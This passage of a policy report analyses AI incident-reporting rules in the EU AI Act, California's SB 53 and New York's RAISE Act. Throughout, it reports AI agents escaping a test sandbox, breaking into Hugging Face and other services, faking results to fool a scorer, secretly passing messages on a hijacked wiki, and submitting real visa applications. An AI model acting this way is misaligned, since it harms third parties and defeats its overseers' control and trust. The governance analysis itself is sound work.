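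OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesman said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical report, the independent report and a new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. These disclosures go well beyond what companies revealed in most of the medical device cases, but they mainly concern the Hugging Face incident, and the statement Boone quotes does not include OpenAI's own count of other incidents.

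If California's account is right, three invited researchers saw far more raw evidence than a state with subpoena power. One likely reason is that METR could not punish OpenAI, while anything OpenAI gave Bonta's office could be used against the company. But METR, unlike the NTSB, could not compel a company to hand over records.

### The two cases compared

| Question | ChatGPT lawsuits | July 2026 break-in |
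|---|---|---|
| Who notices the event? | Usually relatives, sometimes only after a death, though OpenAI's filters may flag messages earlier | Hugging Face notices the attack, and OpenAI later connects it to its own agents |
| Who decides it is reportable? | OpenAI decides what to disclose, while families and states decide whether to sue | Hugging Face and OpenAI each decide what to announce |
| Who writes the account? | Lawyers for each side | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR |
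| Who can read the raw records? | OpenAI, relatives who can open the account, and whoever a court allows | OpenAI has its own records, Hugging Face has its log, and METR has temporary access to part of OpenAI's |
| Who sees the report? | The public sees court filings, but not sealed transcripts | The public sees all three accounts, with METR's redacted by OpenAI |

The break-in produced a fuller public record largely because the victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company with its own logs and security staff. It could announce the attack without asking OpenAI for anything.

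Some victims of the July incident were in a weaker position than Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its agents had also used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the services' owners. If those owners hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves, they depended on OpenAI to find them in its own records and tell them.

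## The European Union's AI incident reporting rules

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report AI incidents. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients doctors see first, must report to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office has already received such reports. Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but because of a July 2026 amendment, it will probably apply to almost nothing until December 2027.

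### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination
- serious harm to property or the environment.

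A near miss, such as a wrong ranking that a nurse corrects in time, doesn't count.

Companies complained that many of these terms were vague, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) gives misclassification as an example of what can go wrong, and says a likely causal link between the system and the harm is enough. The link can also include a human decision. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that a wrong medical analysis counts if a clinician relies on it and the patient comes to harm. Many high-risk systems only advise people, so if such cases didn't count, a provider could avoid reporting by blaming the person who followed the advice.

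The draft is much narrower on fundamental rights. Only significant infringements on a large scale would be reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). That would spare authorities a report about every disputed job application. But discrimination can usually be detected only by comparing many decisions, and the provider or deployer is much more likely than a rejected applicant to have the data to do that.

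### How the provider's own findings trigger a report

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national product safety regulator, of the country where the incident happened. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Event | When the report is due | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries | Immediately | 2 days after awareness |
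| Death | As soon as the provider establishes or suspects a causal relationship | 10 days after awareness |
| Other serious incidents | As soon as the provider establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after awareness |

The final deadlines are a weaker safeguard against slow investigations than they appear, because they run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that hears of an injured patient can therefore say that it knows about an injury but not about a serious incident. Somebody then has to examine the system, and the provider is usually best able to do so. If its engineers conclude that the system probably played no part, the provider has no duty to report.

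An authority could reject a provider's decision not to report, since "reasonable likelihood" requires much less than proof and suspicion is enough after a death. But it would first have to hear about the event from someone else. Unlike the FDA's rules for device manufacturers, Article 73 also doesn't require the provider to record why it decided against reporting.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the normal deadline. Adding the same rule to Article 73 would stop a provider from using an unfinished investigation as a reason to wait.

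Deployers provide a partial check on providers. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report under Article 73. This is stricter than US device rules, under which a hospital normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. An authority that heard from a hospital but not from the provider would know to ask why. But the hospital still has to recognise that the AI system contributed to the harm, and it may know little about how the system works.

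Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### What the provider must preserve and what authorities can demand

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

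Article 73 has only a weak form of preservation duty, which is that the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out an investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider doesn't have to wait for their permission. Because the restriction covers investigations, it may not stop a routine update that replaces the faulty model. It also doesn't mention logs. An amendment modelled on aircraft investigation would require both the provider and the deployer to preserve their records.

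The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, and must notify the Commission immediately. Other parts of the Act let it demand the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and other checks have not been enough. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so an injured person may never learn that it exists.

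The AI Office has more detailed powers over the systems it supervises. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for medical devices and several other uses, at least where a company has built the system on its own model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers of the systems the Office supervises will send their serious incident reports to it. The Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country.

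The AI Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff, seal records and copy data. They can also order the company to keep all data and documents needed to assess its compliance with the AI Act. Such an order could have protected the deleted copy of a chat if the Office had learned of the incident before the provider's normal deletion date. However, the Office may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, so it probably cannot simply give the logs to an injured user for a lawsuit.

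### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For a triage system, the article doesn't expressly require the log to include the patient's data, the ranking or the model version, although a log without them would be of little use in an investigation.

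Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Each party has to keep the logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This limit is sensible for a provider whose customers run its software on their own machines.

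But the phrase can also leave important records outside the duty. Suppose a small company builds a triage system on a large AI developer's model, which it reaches over the internet, and a hospital uses the system. The small company is the provider of the high-risk system and the hospital is the deployer, but the most useful logs are on the developer's servers. If neither the small company nor the hospital controls those logs, Articles 19 and 26 don't oblige anyone to keep them. The small company could ask for access in its contract, but a large developer may not agree.

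Keeping records for six months is enough for some investigations. The Alaska Airlines accident happened 108 days after Boeing's workers closed the door plug, so a six-month rule would have saved the factory's security video. It would not have helped the victims of the Key Largo crash, who asked Tesla for its data four years later.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before those rules were due to begin. The new timetable separates the duty to report from most of the rules that support it:

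| Rule | Place in the AI Act | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are high-risk (Article 6) | Chapter III, Section 1 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keeping logs, and deployers' reports (Articles 19 and 26) | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Providers' reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |

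The 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Commentators disagree about whether Article 73 has been delayed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm writing before the text was final, listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties and described the high-risk rules as delayed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The tracker describes the Omnibus as bringing this duty forward, because the Act originally set August 2027 as the date for such products.

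The tracker is right that the official timetable postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in one of those sections. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), a transitional rule. Under it, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to a system put on the market before the postponed rules begin only if its design changes significantly after that date. This covers every high-risk system now in use. Article 73 is in force, but the better reading is that providers don't yet have to file reports under it.

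The European Commission's enforcement announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), fits this reading. It lists the rules on general-purpose models, transparency and prohibited practices, but not incident reporting for high-risk systems. A court could still disagree, because legislators could have postponed Article 73 by name and did not, which suggests that they may have wanted it to have some effect earlier.

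Under the transitional rule, a company could sell a triage system to private hospitals in November 2027, leave its design substantially unchanged, and never have to report incidents involving it under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For other systems sold before the rules apply, the duty to report will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design, and the provider will be the first to decide that.

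The guidance is late too. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

### Reports about general-purpose models

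The start dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce this requirement.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as the theft of a model's weights), 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. An infrastructure failure or a death is reportable if there is a reasonable suspicion of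 a causal link to the model. After the first report, signatories send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They keep their documentation for at least five years.

These reports should contain more evidence than a typical MAUDE entry. The provider must give the chain of events, the model involved and a description of the evidence it holds. It must also analyze the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any failure of its safeguards. But the provider only has to describe its evidence, so the AI Office must request the evidence itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer. The Office's enforcement unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to TNW.

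The break-in at Hugging Face shows how useful the five-day deadline could be. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal servers. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, the day before agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The AI Office might not have acted in time, but it could have asked OpenAI why it had resumed testing on 7 July.

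It is uncertain whether the duty covered that first event. Article 55 applies to models on the market, which included GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model mainly responsible for the later attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be, and notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. If the incident had involved only unreleased models, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting it.

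Another case tested the definition of harm. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI later filed an incident report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not give the filing date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before announcing anything.

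TNW points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because an agent's escape from its test environment is a warning to regulators even if it harms nobody, like a near miss in aviation. The Code asks for data on near misses only as part of a report about a serious incident they seem connected to.

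According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also check news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they did not discover themselves. They must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission requested further information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. California says OpenAI refused to give it a full account of such incidents, so the answers will be an early test of the AI Office's powers. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers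 tell it.

### When a company withholds evidence in court

Injured people get no compensation through these reports. The main new law on compensation is the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and addresses evidence held by the manufacturer. EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

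Under the directive, an injured person must first give the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. It can also order a party to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a family facing thousands of pages of logs.

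If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The injured person still has to prove the damage and that the defect caused it, but the court presumes the causal link if the harm is typical of the defect. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

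The presumption changes a company's incentives, because losing the argument about the defect may be worse for it than revealing an embarrassing log. But the presumption works only if the court knows that the company has something to disclose. In the Key Largo case, the court knew only because a second copy of the data existed. A company will find it harder to deny having a log that the law requires it to keep. The directive's preamble also treats a product without legally required logging as one that breaks a safety rule, which can lead a court to presume a defect. The AI Act's logging rules will not support that argument until they begin to apply.

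The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A provider that lawfully deletes a log after seven months can no longer disclose it, and the court may have no grounds to penalize the provider for that. The disclosure rule also covers only the two sides in the lawsuit. If the family sues the provider but the hospital has the crucial log, the family must rely on national rules about evidence from third parties.

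A directive takes effect through national legislation, so when courts gain these powers depends on each country's parliament. If a parliament misses the deadline, a family generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. The court can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

### A triage system that misranks a patient

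Suppose a private hospital buys a new triage system in 2029, after all these rules have begun to apply. The AI Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk. On 1 March a woman arrives with jaw pain and nausea, which can be signs of a heart attack. The system gives her a low priority, a busy nurse accepts the ranking, and she dies after waiting five hours.

At first the staff blame overcrowding. On 12 March a hospital review finds that the ranking probably contributed to her death. The hospital must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. If the deadline runs from the hospital's discovery, the provider has until 22 March to report. The provider might argue that the nurse should have overruled the system, but under the draft guidance an indirect link is enough. A stronger argument would be that she would have died anyway. If the provider sincerely did not suspect that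 the system had contributed, it could decide not to report, though the authority would already have heard from the hospital.

If the triage system is also a medical device, as software that guides the treatment of individual patients often is, the manufacturer reports the death under the device rules, which also set a limit of 10 days. Article 73 then covers only breaches of fundamental rights. There might be such a breach if the system regularly ranked women with heart attacks below men, but the hospital would have to check many patients' records to detect that pattern.

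For a triage system that is not a medical device, the answers to the five questions would be:

| Question | Answer in 2029 |
|---|---|
| Who notices the event? | Hospital staff, if they check the ranking after the death |
| Who decides that it is reportable? | The provider, though the hospital must separately inform the authority if it identifies a serious incident |
| Who writes the account? | The provider writes the official report |
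| Who can read the raw records? | The provider and the hospital can read the logs each controls, the authority can demand them, and the family may need a court order |
| Who sees the report? | The national authority and the Commission, with no duty to show the family or the public |

If the same death had happened in early December 2026, the AI Act would not yet have required the hospital to report it, or required the hospital or the provider to keep logs. The provider probably would not have had to report it under Article 73 either. If the system was a medical device, the device rules would still have applied. Otherwise the family would have had to sue under the older liability rules, using whatever records the hospital and the provider had chosen to keep.

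## California's and New York's AI incident reporting laws

California and New York have laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both use the same narrow definition of an incident, which almost certainly excludes a suicide after conversations with a chatbot and, according to California officials, also excludes the break-in at Hugging Face.

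### Which developers and incidents California's law covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Some duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

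Deployers have no duty to report, and neither do developers of smaller models, though the law encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models. The law therefore does not cover some dangerous uses of AI. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto of a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The worm ran on publicly available models that people can install on their own machines, and such models probably fall below the threshold.

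A frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
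- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

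Under these definitions, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report such a theft within five days. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

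### What the state receives

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

OES's form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Even a sparse MAUDE entry usually gives the regulator more information about the product than these four items do.

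Members of the public can also file reports, but OES is required to review only those from developers. A member of the public has to explain why the incident qualifies, which is difficult without the developer's records.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, OES must give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals. If developers file only two or three incident reports in a year, those totals may reveal very little.

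Large developers must also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to dangers from unreleased models, such as the research model in the July break-in. But they are confidential too, and the provision that lets OES pass on incident reports doesn't mention them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise state laws that restrict such sharing, because the federal government will often be better placed to act on threats to national security.

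A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

### Protection for whistleblowers

If a developer hides an incident, its own employees may be the only people who can reveal it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns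 anonymously within the company.

But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a hidden incident might not qualify, and late amendments removed contractors from coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how such changes weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" goes too far, because other employees keep their rights under an older California law to report violations of SB 53.

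### What New York changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The final version takes its definition of a critical safety incident from California, so some older summaries are out of date, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which gives New York's threshold as 100 deaths. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition.

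| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | For covered employees | None |
| Power to write rules on reporting | Only to accept federal standards as a substitute | Broader rulemaking power |

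Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the new office's role, and Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the 24-hour limit. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version also dropped third-party audits and lowered the fines, but it requires large developers to pay fees that fund oversight.

The 72-hour deadline is less strict than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the final text keeps that wording, a developer could investigate for six weeks, decide that the incident qualifies, and still report on time three days later. The new office's power to make rules may matter more than the deadline, because the office could ask for more detail than California does on its form.

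### Would the July break-in or a chatbot death be reportable?

The table applies the shared definition to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to the suicide of a user who had received dangerous advice from a chatbot.

| Kind of incident | Attack on Hugging Face | Suicide of a chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody tampered with the weights |
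| Catastrophe | No, because the known harm was far too small | No, because one death is too few and harmful advice is not on the list of conduct |
| Loss of control | No, because nobody was hurt | Probably not, because the chatbot was running where its developer had put it |
| Deception | Arguable | No, because the chatbot did not deceive its developer |

Whether the attack was reportable therefore depends on the clause about deception. Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research group LawAI, examined the clause in July, when little was known about how the agents had behaved, and found every part of it uncertain.

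One requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, nobody outside the company could tell whether they had hidden anything. METR later found that agents had faked results and tried to fool the test's scorer, which makes deception much easier to argue. OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped its controls by exploiting a software flaw, not by faking results.

The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to make the model deceive its developer. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena also think it was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad.

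The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the law's list of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and about 700 agents took part.

California officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR later published findings that make the attack look closer to the threshold, but OpenAI still had reasonable grounds for thinking that it didn't have to report it.

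A report on the attack might not have helped much anyway. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to send California a short description, two weeks after it had announced the incident publicly. An earlier warning would have been more useful. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its servers. If that event met the definition, California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline, if it had been in force and counted from the same day, would have been 8 July, three days before the attack began.

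The answer is clearer for the chatbot death. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so a family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot that ignores its safety instructions is out of control, but the developer would make the initial decision. Separate deaths could not easily count together as a catastrophe, because the 50 casualties must come from a single incident. A developer could learn of a hundred suicides, each after a separate conversation, and not have to report them. The family could file its own report in California, but OES would not have to review it. According to MultiState, New York has separate rules for chatbots.

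### Who decides, and who has the logs

Both laws depend on the developer to determine that a critical safety incident has occurred. Under California's SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the law doesn't say whether a suspicion is enough. The FDA's rules for device manufacturers are stricter. Their reporting period starts when information reasonably suggests a reportable event, and they must document any decision not to report. SB 53 doesn't require such a record, so an official who later asks why a developer didn't report an incident might find no explanation written at the time.

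SB 53 doesn't require developers to preserve logs after an incident either. Its only retention rule is that developers who redact part of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. The act gives OES no power to demand logs or inspect a company's systems. The attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, as Rob Bonta did after the July break-in, but by then a developer may have deleted them.

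New York's law seems little better on this point. Arnold and Llerena say the existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and they recommend giving agencies investigative powers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends specifying which data developers must preserve.

| Question | California | New York from 2027 |
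|---|---|---|
| Who notices the event? | Usually the developer, though anyone may report | Usually the developer |
| Who decides that it is reportable? | The developer | The developer |
| Who writes the account? | The developer, in a few lines | The developer |
| Who can read the raw records? | The developer, and the attorney general if a subpoena succeeds | The developer, and officials only if they can use other legal powers |
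| Who sees the report? | OES and any officials it chooses to share it with | The new office, which also publishes annual reports |

### The first year of California's law

By early December 2026, OES did not appear to have published how many reports it had received. Its first annual summary is due from 1 January. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

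An OES total of zero could mean that no incident qualified or that developers did not report those that did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Bonta's complaint in the November lawsuit against OpenAI refers to "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), but OES's totals could leave out all of them if none met the law's definition.

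California does not appear to have penalised anyone for failing to report an incident. The best-known allegation under SB 53 is about a different duty, since SB 53 also requires companies to follow their own safety commitments. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its commitments by releasing a coding model (Fortune, 2026). Bonta's lawsuit relies on state laws broader than SB 53.

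### Federal threats to the state laws

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and opponents have tried to override state AI laws in several ways. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes a ban on state AI regulation that Congress struck from a bill, a later attempt to add similar language to a defence bill, and an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission. In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge one. Neither Congress nor a court appears to have blocked either reporting law so far.

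The White House has also begun asking for incident reports. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, traces this to an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic told the government and disclosed the episode in October. A White House task force then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and chose an official to design a process for these disclosures.

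That month three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition of an incident than the states use. It covers any case where an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Both the visa applications and the July break-in seem to fit. The agencies also included near misses, and asked developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate root causes.

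California could give this guidance legal force. SB 53 lets OES accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and failed to meet it would violate SB 53. But developers would have little reason to choose a stricter standard, and the federal one might not require them to send California any reports, so the state could receive fewer. New York's office will have a similar power to approve federal standards.

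### Should the definition stay narrow?

A narrow definition of an incident keeps the number of reports small enough for officials to read each one. Under a broader definition, they could miss a serious warning among trivial ones. The FDA turned to summary reports because its staff could not keep up with individual ones. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to capture every cyber incident at an AI company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, identifies how to sort incoming incident information as one of the state's most important early decisions.

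Reports can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a detailed account of it would have helped criminals until someone fixed it. Hoefer adds that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. Requiring developers to describe more incidents gives them more reason to describe them vaguely or avoid looking for them.

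But a state could require reports of many more incidents and still keep the technical details confidential. It could probably handle the volume, at least for incidents in which agents escape their developers' control. If ten developers each had 80 such incidents a year, the state would receive 800 reports, compared with the FDA's two million. Chatbot failures would be far more common, but the state could accept summaries of those that harmed nobody.

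Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the government will learn little it doesn't already know if developers have to report only mass casualties and similar disasters. The clause about deception covers less obvious incidents, but officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer or increased a catastrophic risk until they have the facts that a report should provide. Arnold and Llerena argue that because the states ask for so little information, they could reasonably ask for it more often.

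This seems the better argument. California could adapt the FDA's rule for malfunctions, which requires a report of any fault that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. That would cover a stolen model or an escaped agent before anyone got hurt, but not harmless glitches. Developers would have to judge what might have happened, as medical device manufacturers already do.

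Some change is likely. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. GovAI recommends covering near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the most serious.

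Newsom's office has said that SB 53 was meant to adapt to new threats, but its annual review covers only which models and developers count as "frontier", so any change to what counts as an incident would have to come from the legislature. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, independent safety testing and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

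## Reports from users, deployers and other outsiders

California does not have to review the incident reports it receives from the public, but several proposals would give outsiders a larger role. Users and deployers often see harm from an AI system before its provider hears of it, and other outsiders sometimes find what a company has missed or kept quiet about. For example, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki.

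### What people notice and monitors miss

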